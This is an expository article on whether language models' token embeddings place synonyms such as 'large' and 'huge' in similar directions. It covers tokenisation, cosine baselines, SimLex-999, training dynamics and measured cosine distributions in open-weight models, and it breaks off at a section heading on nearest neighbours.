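# Do Language Models' Token Embeddings Encode Similarity of Meaning? The Case of "Large" and "Huge"

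## What is a token embedding, and why test it with "large" and "huge"?

A language model is a neural network that, given a passage of text, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that make up the model's input and output. Because the network computes with numbers, it represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the token's embedding. The model learns these embeddings in training along with the rest of its parameters.

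Vectors that programs learn from text can reflect what words mean. In a famous 2013 example from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near the one for "queen". So one might expect a modern language model to give "large" and "huge", which mean nearly the same thing, vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Whether it does depends a good deal on which vectors one compares and how similar their directions must be to count as close.

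### From text to hidden state

Suppose the text is "They live in a large house". A program called a tokeniser first splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "large" becomes the token " large". Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. This row is the token's input embedding. According to *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026), vocabularies typically have 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, and rows typically have 768 to 8,192 numbers, or dimensions.

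Mathematically, the lookup is a matrix multiplication. Each token number *i* has a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives row *i*. Any two different one-hot vectors are at right angles to each other, so they contain no information about whether " large" and " huge" are related. The rows of the embedding matrix start out as random numbers, so if the two rows end up alike, the similarity comes from training.

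A token's input embedding also doesn't depend on the neighbouring tokens or the token's position, as Luisto (2025) points out in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*. "Large" gets the same vector in "a large house" as in "the suspect is still at large".

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, context is added after the embedding step, as the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the existing vector. The running total at a token's position is its hidden state, which starts as the input embedding and normally keeps the same number of dimensions throughout. By the middle of the stack, the hidden state for "large" in "at large" may have little in common with the one in "a large house", although both began as the same embedding.

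To get from its last hidden state back to a token, the model uses a second vector for each token in the vocabulary, the output embedding (often called the unembedding). It takes the dot product of the hidden state with every output embedding, which gives one score per token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. After "They live in a very", the scores for " large" and " huge" come from the same hidden state, so any difference between their probabilities comes entirely from the difference between their output embeddings.

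Tied models use a single matrix for both input and output. Untied models learn a separate matrix for each, so "the vector for *large*" could mean either of two vectors, which may have different neighbours. Guha also finds that tied matrices tend to have a different overall structure from untied ones, so a measurement is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of model it came from.

### One word, several rows

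Even on the input side, one word usually has more than one embedding. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count up to six forms of the same word in a vocabulary: lower case, capitalised and all capitals, each with and without a leading space. For "large" these would be " large", "large", " Large", "Large", " LARGE" and "LARGE". Each form is a separate entry with its own row, which is learned only from that form's occurrences in the training text.

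Land and Meister found extensive duplication in cl100k, an OpenAI tokeniser. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole. These appear in 4.2 forms on average, and 771 appear in all six. The rarer form of a common word can get as few training updates as a rare word. There is some evidence that this duplication makes models worse at predicting text. When Land and Meister trained small English models with tokenisers that give a word the same entry with or without a space before it, the models predicted held-out text 0.4 to 1 percent better. The same change made no significant difference in Korean.

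Some of the separation is useful, though, because capital letters carry information that models use. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, put part of a text in capitals and the rest in lower case, and found that models gave more of their attention (the mechanism by which one position draws on others) to the capitalised part. This held for every text model they tested that doesn't reason at length before it answers. So one shouldn't expect the rows for " large" and " LARGE" to be identical, and comparing " large" with "Huge" would mix differences in capitalisation and spacing with any difference in meaning. It makes sense to compare matching forms, and the lower-case forms with a leading space are the natural choice because they are the most common in running text.

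A rare word may have no row in the embedding table. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects models, explains that the algorithm that builds a vocabulary picks its entries mainly by frequency. Larger vocabularies have room for more rare words, and the tokeniser cuts everything else into pieces. "Gargantuan" is a synonym for "huge", but a model whose tokeniser splits it has embeddings only for the fragments, so the later layers have to put the meaning together. One form of an ordinary word can also be split. In cl100k, " together" is a single token, while "together" without the space becomes "to" plus "gether", and Land and Meister found 5,178 words that are whole in one form and split in the other. This is a practical reason for testing with "large" and "huge", which are both common enough that one can expect a row for each, at least with a space in front.

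### When do two vectors point the same way?

The dot product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is 5 for both of these. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

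Here that gives 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on the angle. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Angles matter because, as Guha notes, a transformer's layers get information from a hidden state by taking its dot product with vectors of learned weights. A dot product is the two vectors' lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so two hidden states that point the same way have the same dot product with every weight vector, up to a scale factor. Most models also rescale hidden states to a standard size before each layer, which removes much of the effect of length.

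The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. If we rotate the coordinate system so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector, scaled to length 1. The mean is 0 because that coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/*d*, which gives the standard deviation. It is 0.036 for *d* = 768, the embedding size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and 0.016 for *d* = 4,096, as in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this calculation as a yardstick for the embeddings in search systems, and adds that in 768 dimensions about 99.7 percent of random pairs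 have a cosine within 0.108 of zero.

In many dimensions, nearly all pairs of random vectors are close to perpendicular, so a cosine that looks small can be much larger than chance would produce. For example, a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, but in 768 dimensions it is more than eight standard deviations from zero.

Two tokens' rows therefore count as pointing in similar directions only if their cosine is well above the random baseline. If we compared the row for " large" with 50,000 random rows of 768 numbers, about 135 would have a cosine above 0.108 or below -0.108. Roughly half of those would be positive, so a search for neighbours would find dozens by chance. Naming the pair in advance avoids this problem. *LLaCO* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, gives a sense of scale for trained models. In the models it covers, roughly 95 to 99.9 percent of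 token pairs have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, and a token has on average between about 0.4 and 12 neighbours with a cosine above 0.3.

A cosine of 0.3 is a strong signal in such a model, but it doesn't make two vectors interchangeable, since only 9 percent of the squared length of either one lies along the other. Calling it strong also assumes that the rows spread out in all directions, which isn't true of every model. Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 across all pairs of tokens in the small GPT-2, so 0.3 would be unremarkable there.

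### Similar in meaning, or merely associated

"Close in meaning" also needs defining, because people often confuse semantic similarity with association. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) distinguishes the two. A car is similar to a bike because both have wheels and are means of transport. Cars and petrol are associated, since they go together in the world and in text, but they are entirely different kinds of thing. Semantic similarity in this sense is strongest between synonyms.

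The distinction between similarity and association matters for models that learn from text, because associated words often appear near each other. A test that mixes the two would give a model credit for putting "coffee" next to "cup". Hill and colleagues found this fault in WordSim-353, then the most popular benchmark of word similarity, which gives "coffee" and "cup" a score of 6.8 out of 10.

Their alternative, SimLex-999, is a list of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity. They drew 900 of the pairs from a database of free associations, which psychologists built by giving people a word and asking for the first related word that came to mind. To get pairs with no association, they recombined words from those 900 at random and kept 99 of the results. The list has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs.

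The researchers recruited 500 US residents online, all native English speakers, to rate the pairs. The instructions gave examples of synonyms (cup and mug) and near-synonyms (alligator and crocodile) rather than a definition of similarity, and warned that car and tyre are related but not similar. Each person rated 119 pairs on a slider from 0 to 6, so about 50 people rated each pair. The researchers then dropped 99 raters who failed check questions or whose answers differed too much from everyone else's, which left at least 36 for every pair. The published scores run from 0 to 10.

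Agreement between raters averaged 0.67 on a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that two people put the pairs in the same order. It was highest for adjectives. Hill and colleagues suspect this is because many of the adjective pairs sit on a single scale, such as the one from freezing to hot. Size is another such scale. The three types of word-vector model that they compared by word class also did best on adjectives. On the list as a whole, though, no model of the time came close to the human level, and the models' correlations with the ratings ran from 0.10 to 0.41. This makes "large" and "huge" an easy case. If their embeddings aren't similar, there's little reason to hope for more from abstract nouns, but a good result would be weaker evidence about the rest of the vocabulary.

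Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, has a copy of the ratings. Five of the rated adjective pairs form a small test with controls.

| Pair | Similarity (0–10) | Association (0–10) | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| large, big | 9.55 | 0.68 | near-synonyms |
| large, huge | 9.47 | 2.00 | near-synonyms |
| tiny, huge | 0.60 | 0.15 | opposites |
| large, flexible | 0.48 | 0 | unrelated |
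| huge, dumb | 0.48 | 0 | unrelated |

The association column, which comes from the free-association database, shows that the high similarity rating for "large" and "huge" doesn't just reflect how readily one word brings the other to mind. In the same Hugging Face copy, "clothes" and "closet" have a much stronger association (4.83) but a similarity of only 3.27.

The controls guard against different mistakes. If " large" were as close to " flexible" as to " huge", the cosine would reflect something adjectives have in common, or perhaps how often the words occur, rather than size. "Tiny" and "huge" are a harder control because they are opposites, yet both describe size and fit into the same sentences. For example, a house can be tiny or huge. A model could place all the size words close together, so a high cosine between " large" and " huge" would be less impressive if " tiny" were just as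 near. The human ratings don't separate these cases, because people gave opposites and unrelated words almost the same low score, and a cosine may well treat the two differently.

Five pairs can illustrate a pattern, but establishing one takes the whole list or something like it. The raters also judged the words without a surrounding sentence, so their ratings suit input embeddings, which don't depend on context either, better than hidden states.

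### The table and the network

One question is whether the cosine between the embedding matrix's rows for " large" and " huge" is well above chance and above the controls. This can be answered by reading rows from a file, without running the model. Another question is whether the network treats the two words as similar, so that replacing one with the other barely changes the later hidden states and the predictions. This requires running the model, and preferably also intervening on it by changing a vector partway through and observing the effect on the output.

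The similarity of the rows for "large" and "huge" doesn't determine how similarly the network treats the two words. Suppose each row has length 1 and a component of 0.5 along a shared "big size" direction, and the rest of one row is at right angles to the rest of the other. Their cosine is only 0.25, but a layer whose weights point along the shared direction gets 0.5 from both and can then add the same update to both hidden states. Conversely, two rows with a cosine of 0.9 may differ mainly along one direction, and if later layers depend heavily on that direction, the network will treat the two words quite differently.

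## Why would training give synonyms similar embeddings?

Training only adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the tokens that come next in the text. No label marks "large" and "huge" as synonyms. Their embeddings start out random, so if they end up pointing in similar directions, it must be because the two words are used similarly in text.

### Words that keep similar company

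The distributional hypothesis is the claim that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with different meanings also occur in different contexts, and J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". "Large" and "huge" fit the hypothesis well, since both can follow "a very" and come before "house" or "majority", but so can their opposite, "tiny".

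word2vec, the 2013 program behind the "king" and "queen" example, learns its vectors from exactly this kind of evidence. In its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, every word has one vector for when it is the word in focus and another for when it is a neighbour. As *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) describes the procedure, the program slides a window of varying width over the text and collects pairs of words that occur near each other. For each real pair it also makes up *k* false ones, by keeping the focus word and drawing random neighbours. Training raises the dot product of the two vectors in a real pair and lowers it in a false one.

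A year later, Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the vectors end up representing. Suppose "large" and "house" turn up *n* times as a real pair and *m* times as a false one. The objective for this pair is *n* log σ(x) + *m* log σ(−x), where x is the dot product of the two vectors and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = log(*n*/*m*). If the program draws false neighbours in proportion to how common they are, *m* is about *k* times the number of meetings one would expect by chance, so the best dot product is

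x = log(*n* / expected by chance) − log *k*

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. If they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. So word2vec behaves as if it were factorising a large table into two matrices of vectors. The table has a row for every word, a column for every neighbour and a shifted PMI in each cell. The program never builds this table, but words with similar rows in it get similar vectors.

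The proof assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words, as *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out, but real word vectors have a few hundred, so they have to compress the table. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), they keep the strongest patterns (the top eigenmodes) of a normalised co-occurrence table that is close to PMI. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adds that extra dimensions bring in progressively finer patterns. Leaving out the finest patterns should make the vectors for synonyms more similar, because whatever separates "large" from "huge" is probably fine detail.

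In the same analysis, however, if the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors equals that pair's entry in the normalised table. That entry reflects how often the two words appear near each other, which is closer to association than to similarity.

### The pull on a single embedding

The reason training would give synonyms similar embeddings can already be seen in the simplest next-token model, which has no layers and uses only the current token. A full language model also predicts the next token, but it uses all the preceding text and passes it through many layers.

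If e is the current token's input embedding and U is the matrix of output embeddings, with one row per token in the vocabulary, then the model's scores, or logits, are U·e. The softmax function turns them into probabilities p by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the next token in the training text is y, the loss is −log p(y), which is small when p(y) is high.

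Backpropagation works out how the loss changes with each number in e. The derivative of the loss with respect to token j's score is p(j), minus 1 if j is the token that actually came next. Written as a vector over the vocabulary, this is p minus the one-hot vector for y. The scores depend on e through U, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to e is Uᵀ(p − one-hot(y)). Averaging over every place where the token occurs turns the one-hot vectors into q, the observed distribution of next tokens. It leaves p alone, because this model makes the same prediction every time it sees the token. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so

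update to e ∝ Uᵀ(q − p)

Each update moves e towards the output embeddings of tokens that come next more often than the model predicts, and away from those that come next less often. The formula has no term for meaning. "Large" and "huge" get similar updates to the extent that similar words follow them.

As an example with invented figures, suppose only four words can come next ("number", "mistake", "house" and "schedule"), U is the identity matrix, and all input embeddings start at zero. Every score is then zero, so the model gives each word a probability of 0.25, and the first update is proportional to q − 0.25.

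| | number | mistake | house | schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q after "large" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| q after "huge" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| q after "flexible" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| first update, "large" | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| first update, "huge" | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| first update, "flexible" | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.55 |

The updates for "large" and "huge" have a dot product of 0.035 and a squared length of 0.075 each, so their cosine is 0.035/0.075, or 0.47. For "large" and "flexible" the cosine is −0.83. After one step, the two size words point in related directions and "flexible" points in roughly the opposite direction. Nearly all of the similarity between "large" and "huge" comes from "schedule", which rarely follows either word.

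If training continues with U fixed, each embedding converges to the point where p equals q. There, e is the logarithm of q, shifted so that its entries add up to zero. The cosine is then 0.82 between "large" and "huge" and −0.89 between "large" and "flexible". "Large" and "huge" are still about 35 degrees apart even when p equals q, because "number" and "mistake" follow them at different rates.

The identity matrix is a fairly realistic choice early in training. The dot product of two updates is (q₁ − p₁)ᵀUUᵀ(q₂ − p₂), where the entries of UUᵀ are the dot products between output embeddings. These embeddings start out random and nearly orthogonal, so UUᵀ is roughly a multiple of the identity. Later, they acquire structure that can bring synonyms closer. In the extreme case where "number" and "mistake" had the same output embedding, the difference between "large" and "huge" would cancel out,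 and their updates would be identical.

Opposites are a problem here too, because nothing in the update rule makes updates more similar for synonyms than for opposites. If "tiny" has an equally invented distribution of (0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.05), its first update has a cosine of 0.88 with that of "huge", much higher than the 0.47 between "huge" and "large". Other figures could reverse this result.

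### Probability signatures

Real models have many layers and don't start from zero. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, looked at how much of this picture survives. They used gradient flow, an idealisation of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small, and began with a model that adds up the embeddings of all its input tokens and multiplies the sum by U. For a token that appears in a fraction *r* of the inputs, the embedding changes at a rate of approximately

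*r* Uᵀ(φʸ − (1/V) U E φˣ)

V is the size of the vocabulary and E is the embedding matrix, with one embedding per column. The formula leaves out terms that don't depend on the data and some smaller ones. φʸ is the distribution of correct answers when the token is in the input, which corresponds to q above. φˣ gives how often each other token appears alongside it in the input. The φˣ term comes from the model's own predictions. When scores are small, the softmax gives every token about 1/V plus a small amount proportional to its score, and the average score depends on which tokens appear together. Yao and Xu call distributions like φʸ and φˣ probability signatures.

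Three addition tasks test whether each signature can shape embeddings on its own. Each input is a number z and two "anchor" numbers from 11 to 20, and the answer is the sum of all three. Each task checks whether the anchors' embeddings end up in order, with 11 closer to 12 than to 20.

In plain addition, z comes from the same 40 numbers whatever the anchors are, so larger anchors go with larger answers, while the numbers that accompany an anchor stay the same. A second version chooses z so that every pair of anchors leads to the same range of answers, and only the accompanying numbers differ. In modular addition, the total wraps round when it gets too large, so every anchor has the same distribution of answers and the same accompanying numbers. The anchors then differ only in which z goes with which answer.

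| Task | What distinguishes the anchors | Model that only adds embeddings | Model with a nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | answers | ordered quickly | ordered quickly |
| Same range of answers | accompanying numbers | ordered more slowly | ordered more slowly |
| Modular addition | the combination only | almost all in one direction | ordered, after more steps |

The results match the formula, including its prediction that the φˣ term would work more slowly than φʸ because it carries a factor of 1/V. The linear model's result on the modular task is the most relevant to synonyms. The ten anchors were statistically indistinguishable to that model, and their embeddings converged on nearly the same direction, which left the model unable to solve the task. The network with a nonlinear step, which could use the combinations, solved the task and separated the anchors.

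Yao and Xu then trained small transformers on text. The models used the architecture of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, with 12 layers and embeddings of 512 numbers. Each model made one pass over one of five parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text. The parts were scientific papers, mathematics exercises, web pages, biomedical articles and English Wikipedia. For a language model, the theory gives the leading term in the update to an input embedding as *r* Uᵀφ, where φ is now the distribution of the next token. The leading term for an output embedding involves the tokens that come immediately before.

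For each part of the Pile, Yao and Xu took the 10,000 most frequent tokens, which make about 50 million pairs. For every pair, they computed the cosine between the two input embeddings and the cosine between the two next-token distributions. The two sets of cosines were correlated, most strongly among the pairs with the most similar embeddings, which is the range that matters for "large" and "huge". They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2.

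For example, tokens such as "/a", "/b" and "/c" appear in the mathematics data as denominators, usually followed by an asterisk or a closing bracket, and their embeddings became very similar. The exception was "/e", which never occurs in that data. An input embedding gets no gradient from text that doesn't contain its token, so training on that data didn't move the embedding of "/e" toward the others.

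Yao and Xu also compared these statistics with Qwen2.5-3B, which Alibaba had trained on its own, much larger dataset. The model's input and output embeddings are tied, so training adjusts each token's row according to both the tokens that follow it and those that come before. The combined statistics from the five subsets reproduced the main blocks of similar embeddings in the released model and the order of the digits from 0 to 9. They caution that this may not work for every model, since the outcome depends on the initial values and the real training data.

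All of this is evidence that next-token statistics shape embeddings, but the evidence is less direct for a deep transformer than for the addition models. The formula for the transformer leaves out everything the layers do, and Yao and Xu leave attention to future work.

### Simple statistics first

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026), a follow-up, takes the layers into account and examines what embeddings learn at each stage of training. It sorts probability signatures by how much context they involve. The zeroth-order signature of "large" is the distribution of the next token. The first-order signature also includes one other token from the context. For example, if "suspect" appears earlier in the sentence, "large" is more likely to be part of "at large", so a full stop is more likely than usual to come next and "house" is less likely. Higher orders involve more context tokens.

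Yao and colleagues found that embeddings reflect the zeroth-order signature first and the higher-order ones later. Their explanation depends on the model starting from small random values. Each extra context token multiplies its term in the gradient by another embedding, which makes the term smaller when the embeddings are small. If the initial values have a standard deviation of *d*^(−γ) with γ above 1/2, the order-*m* term is smaller than the zeroth-order one by a factor of about *d*^(−mγ). For *d* = 1,024, and ignoring constants, each extra context token shrinks the term at least 32-fold. This difference disappears as the embeddings grow during training. Under some further assumptions (chiefly that the embeddings become large), all orders eventually contribute on the same scale, with the highest order contributing most.

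Several small experiments support this. In one, a model learned to multiply two numbers from 1 to 20. Early in training, the number embeddings formed clusters such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and {3, 6, 12}, which are also the clusters in the zeroth-order statistics. In modular addition with the numbers 1 to 40, every number has the same zeroth-order signature, so the embeddings first lined up in nearly one direction and the model made no progress. They later spread out into a ring, which let the model solve the task. For a while, a model with fixed random embeddings did better than one with trainable embeddings, because random vectors are easier to tell apart than nearly parallel ones. The tendency towards similar directions therefore doesn't always help prediction.

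In a full transformer, the gradient that reaches an embedding is a sum over several paths. On the direct path, the embedding of "large" gets a gradient from predicting the next token, as in the simplest model. Through attention, it also gets gradients from predictions at later positions. In "a large old house", for instance, the model can use "large" at the position of "old" to predict "house", so that prediction also affects the embedding of "large". The size of this effect depends on how much attention the token receives. When Yao and colleagues trained an attention-only model on sequences with one relevant token and seven noise tokens, attention to the noise tokens fell almost to zero, and their embeddings hardly changed after that.

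They also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, code and mathematics. At each stage of training, they measured how strongly the cosines between embeddings correlated with the cosines between next-token distributions for the 200 most frequent tokens. The correlation rose rapidly from almost zero to a peak near the start of training, then gradually fell to a stable level above zero. To test the first-order statistics, they fitted a simple projection from these statistics to the embeddings of some of the tokens and used it to predict the similarities among the rest. The prediction error dropped early in training and stayed low.

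The rise and fall in the correlation is the more persuasive result because it required no fitting. The researchers fitted the projection again at each stage, so its low error shows that the first-order statistics contain the information in the embeddings, but not that they caused it to be there. The 200 most frequent tokens in any corpus are mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of", so neither result is much evidence about adjectives.

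The statistics contain some information about meaning before any model learns from them. When Yao and colleagues plotted the next-token distributions from the same corpus, the days of the week formed a cycle, numbers lay along a curve in roughly the right order, and colours, countries, family roles and programming languages formed separate groups.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reaches a compatible view by a different method. It treats the vectors for words and contexts as free parameters and finds that concepts emerge as the principal components of the training data's statistics. It also shows that the order of learning isn't fixed, because with a suitable weighting of the loss, the model learned all the components at the same time instead of in turn.

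If models do learn simple statistics first, the embeddings of "large" and "huge" should move closer together early in training, because the two words come before many of the same nouns, and their differences should emerge later. None of these experiments tracked this pair.

### From similar contexts to nearby embeddings

Gradient analyses describe how embeddings move during training, while Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a theorem about where they must end up if the model predicts well. The theorem concerns output embeddings, so for a next-token model the relevant context is only the text before the word.

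By Bayes' rule, the probability of a context given the word "large" is proportional to the probability of "large" given that context, times the probability of the context. A model that accurately predicts words from contexts therefore captures the distribution of contexts in which each word occurs. The model scores "large" and "huge" against the same hidden state, so if their output embeddings are close, it has to give them nearly equal probabilities in every context.

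Wang measures how different two words' contexts are with the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let Δ be the distance between the two output embeddings, ε the model's average prediction error and π the frequency of the rarer word. Then

√(1 − exp(−b²Δ²/8)) − √(ε/π) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²Δ²/8)) + √(ε/π)

where b and B are constants. When ε is close to zero, words with similar contexts must have nearby output embeddings, and words with clearly different contexts must have embeddings that stay apart. Bertolotti and Cazzola's 2024 theorems, which concern tied models, are close relatives of this result.

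The theorem has three assumptions. The average prediction error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, must be at most ε. The model must compute scores as dot products and convert them with a softmax, as most language models do. The hidden states must vary by an amount between a lower and an upper bound along every direction in which output embeddings differ. If there were no lower bound, two words' embeddings could differ greatly along a direction in which all hidden states are alike, without affecting which contexts the model associates with each word.

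The bound is weak for ordinary words. Suppose a fairly common word makes up one token in 10,000. For the error term √(ε/π) to be as small as 0.1, ε would have to be one millionth of a nat (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). With an error of 0.01 nats, the term is 10, which rules nothing out because H can't exceed 1. Wang acknowledges that the result is unreliable for rare tokens. At realistic levels of error, the theorem seems to indicate only the direction of the effect, even for a word like "huge".

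Word frequency can also keep synonyms from having identical output embeddings. In a model without a separate bias for each token, two words with identical output embeddings would always get the same probability. "Large" is considerably more common than "huge", so their output embeddings would have to differ even if the two words appeared in the same contexts.

Wang simulated a vocabulary of 48 tokens in 16 groups of three perfect synonyms, which had the same contexts but different frequencies. Wang then trained a small tied transformer with 16-dimensional embeddings on 500,000 examples, without giving it any information about the groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the difference between contexts, and the embeddings matched the contexts better as the prediction error fell. This is good evidence that the mechanism works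 for perfect synonyms, but real synonyms are rarely interchangeable.

### What limits the pull

Real synonyms have different collocations, the words they habitually occur with. English speakers say "a large number" and "by and large", but not "by and huge". A model has to represent these differences to predict the next token well. In the four-word example, if "large" and "huge" are equally common and have to share a single embedding, the model's best prediction is the average of their two distributions, (0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.05). This raises its loss by about 0.034 nats each time either word occurs. The increase is small but recurs throughout training, so training consistently favors keeping the two rows apart.

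Another problem is that rare tokens get few updates. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracked embeddings during training and found that less frequent words stay closer to their initial random vectors, even at the end. However, they move further each time they occur than common words do. One likely reason is that common optimisers, such as Adam, divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a parameter that seldom gets a gradient takes relatively large steps. Frequent words settle earlier in training. The study found the same patterns in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It couldn't separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical function, since the most common words are mostly function words.

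Any randomness left over from initialization lowers the cosine. Suppose a trained row is the sum of a learned part and a leftover random part of the same length. If the learned parts of two rows have a cosine of 0.82, as in the example above, the complete rows have a cosine of about 0.41, because the random parts are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the learned parts. The size of this effect depends on the initial scale. GPT-2's token embeddings start with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the default in PyTorch, a widely used library, is 1, so a model that keeps the default starts with much larger random values. Common tokens such as " large" and " huge" should be less affected than rarer forms such as " LARGE".

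The same study found that embeddings gradually become ordered by frequency rank during training. This also makes the embeddings of "large" and "huge" slightly less similar, since "large" is more common.

The loss doesn't require synonyms to have similar input embeddings. It depends only on the model's predictions, and later layers can treat two words alike even when the cosine similarity between their embeddings is low, as in the earlier example of a shared "big size" direction. Gradient descent does tend to push the embeddings of synonyms in similar directions, but once later layers treat the words alike, moving their embeddings closer would reduce the loss only slightly.

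Even for output embeddings, which are more directly linked to predictions, the loss does not fully determine the cosine between two words. Wang notes that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the hidden states, and a compensating one to the output embeddings, without changing any prediction. For example, the output embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every output embedding and divide the first coordinate of every hidden state by three, all the scores stay the same, but the two vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Models with the same loss can therefore give the same pair of words very different cosines, and the cosine in a particular model depends on its starting values, optimiser and architecture.

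## How similar are the embeddings of synonyms in trained models?

The training loss allows many different cosines between "large" and "huge", so finding out how similar synonyms' embeddings are requires measuring them in trained models. This is fairly easy with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In most of the larger ones, nearly every pair of input embeddings is close to perpendicular, and the pairs with a high cosine are mostly different forms of one word. Different words with related meanings have only mildly similar embeddings, but ranking pairs of words by cosine gives roughly the same order as ranking them by people's judgments of similarity.

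### The spread of cosines in open models

Guha computed the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in each of 45 open-weight models. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, gives about 512 million pairs. In most models the cosines form a narrow peak close to zero, much like those of the random vectors that training starts from. But the peak is slightly above zero, and the right tail, where pairs of related tokens appear, is longer than the left.

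The training objective doesn't explicitly reward near-orthogonal embeddings, but Guha hypothesizes that they help the model avoid interference. If the embeddings of two unrelated words overlapped a lot, a layer that responds to some property of one word would also respond, wrongly, to the other. This is plausible, but the cosines alone can't confirm it, since random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway and training may not have changed that.

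Guha separates related pairs from incidental ones with the threshold μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the cosines in a model. Guha describes this threshold as a heuristic, and it is a loose one. Luisto found that the cosines of 13 smaller models are close to normally distributed after rescaling, and about 2.3 percent of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a vocabulary of 32,000, a typical token would then have more than 700 others above the threshold, most of them unrelated to it. So a cosine below the threshold is good evidence that the embedding matrix doesn't encode two words as similar, but a cosine just above it is weak evidence that it does.

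The threshold is more useful for comparing models. For random vectors in *d* dimensions, it would be about 2/√*d*. The table compares this value with Guha's measurements for eight of the models.

| Model | Dimensions | Measured μ + 2σ | Same threshold for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
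| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.044 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 2,880 | 0.281 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 0.294 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 |

The 45 models fall into two classes, 31 with a threshold below 0.1 and 14 with a threshold above 0.2. Even in the low class, embeddings overlap more than random vectors would, by a factor of about 1.4 in Phi 2 and 3 in the largest Llama 3.1, so training changed the matrix even in models whose embeddings are near-orthogonal. Within the low class, models with more dimensions tend to have lower thresholds.

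In the high class, the average pair of tokens has a clearly positive cosine, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Gemma 7B is an extreme case, where even a cosine of 0.99 between two words would fall below the threshold. Guha doesn't investigate why. Most models in this class have relatively few dimensions, and nearly all have tied input and output embeddings, although tying doesn't explain every case.

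Because models fall into two classes, interpreting a cosine requires knowing which model it comes from. In Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine of 0.25 between two words is more than four times the threshold and a strong sign that training has brought the words together. In Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from the same company, the same cosine is below the threshold and well within the range of unrelated pairs. GPT-2 isn't among Guha's models, but it would belong to the high class. Many demonstrations of embeddings use it because it is small and open. Luisto's mean of 0.270 and standard deviation of 0.054 for the small version give a threshold of 0.38, and the threshold for the medium version is 0.40.

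### Nearest neighbours are mostly variants of the same word

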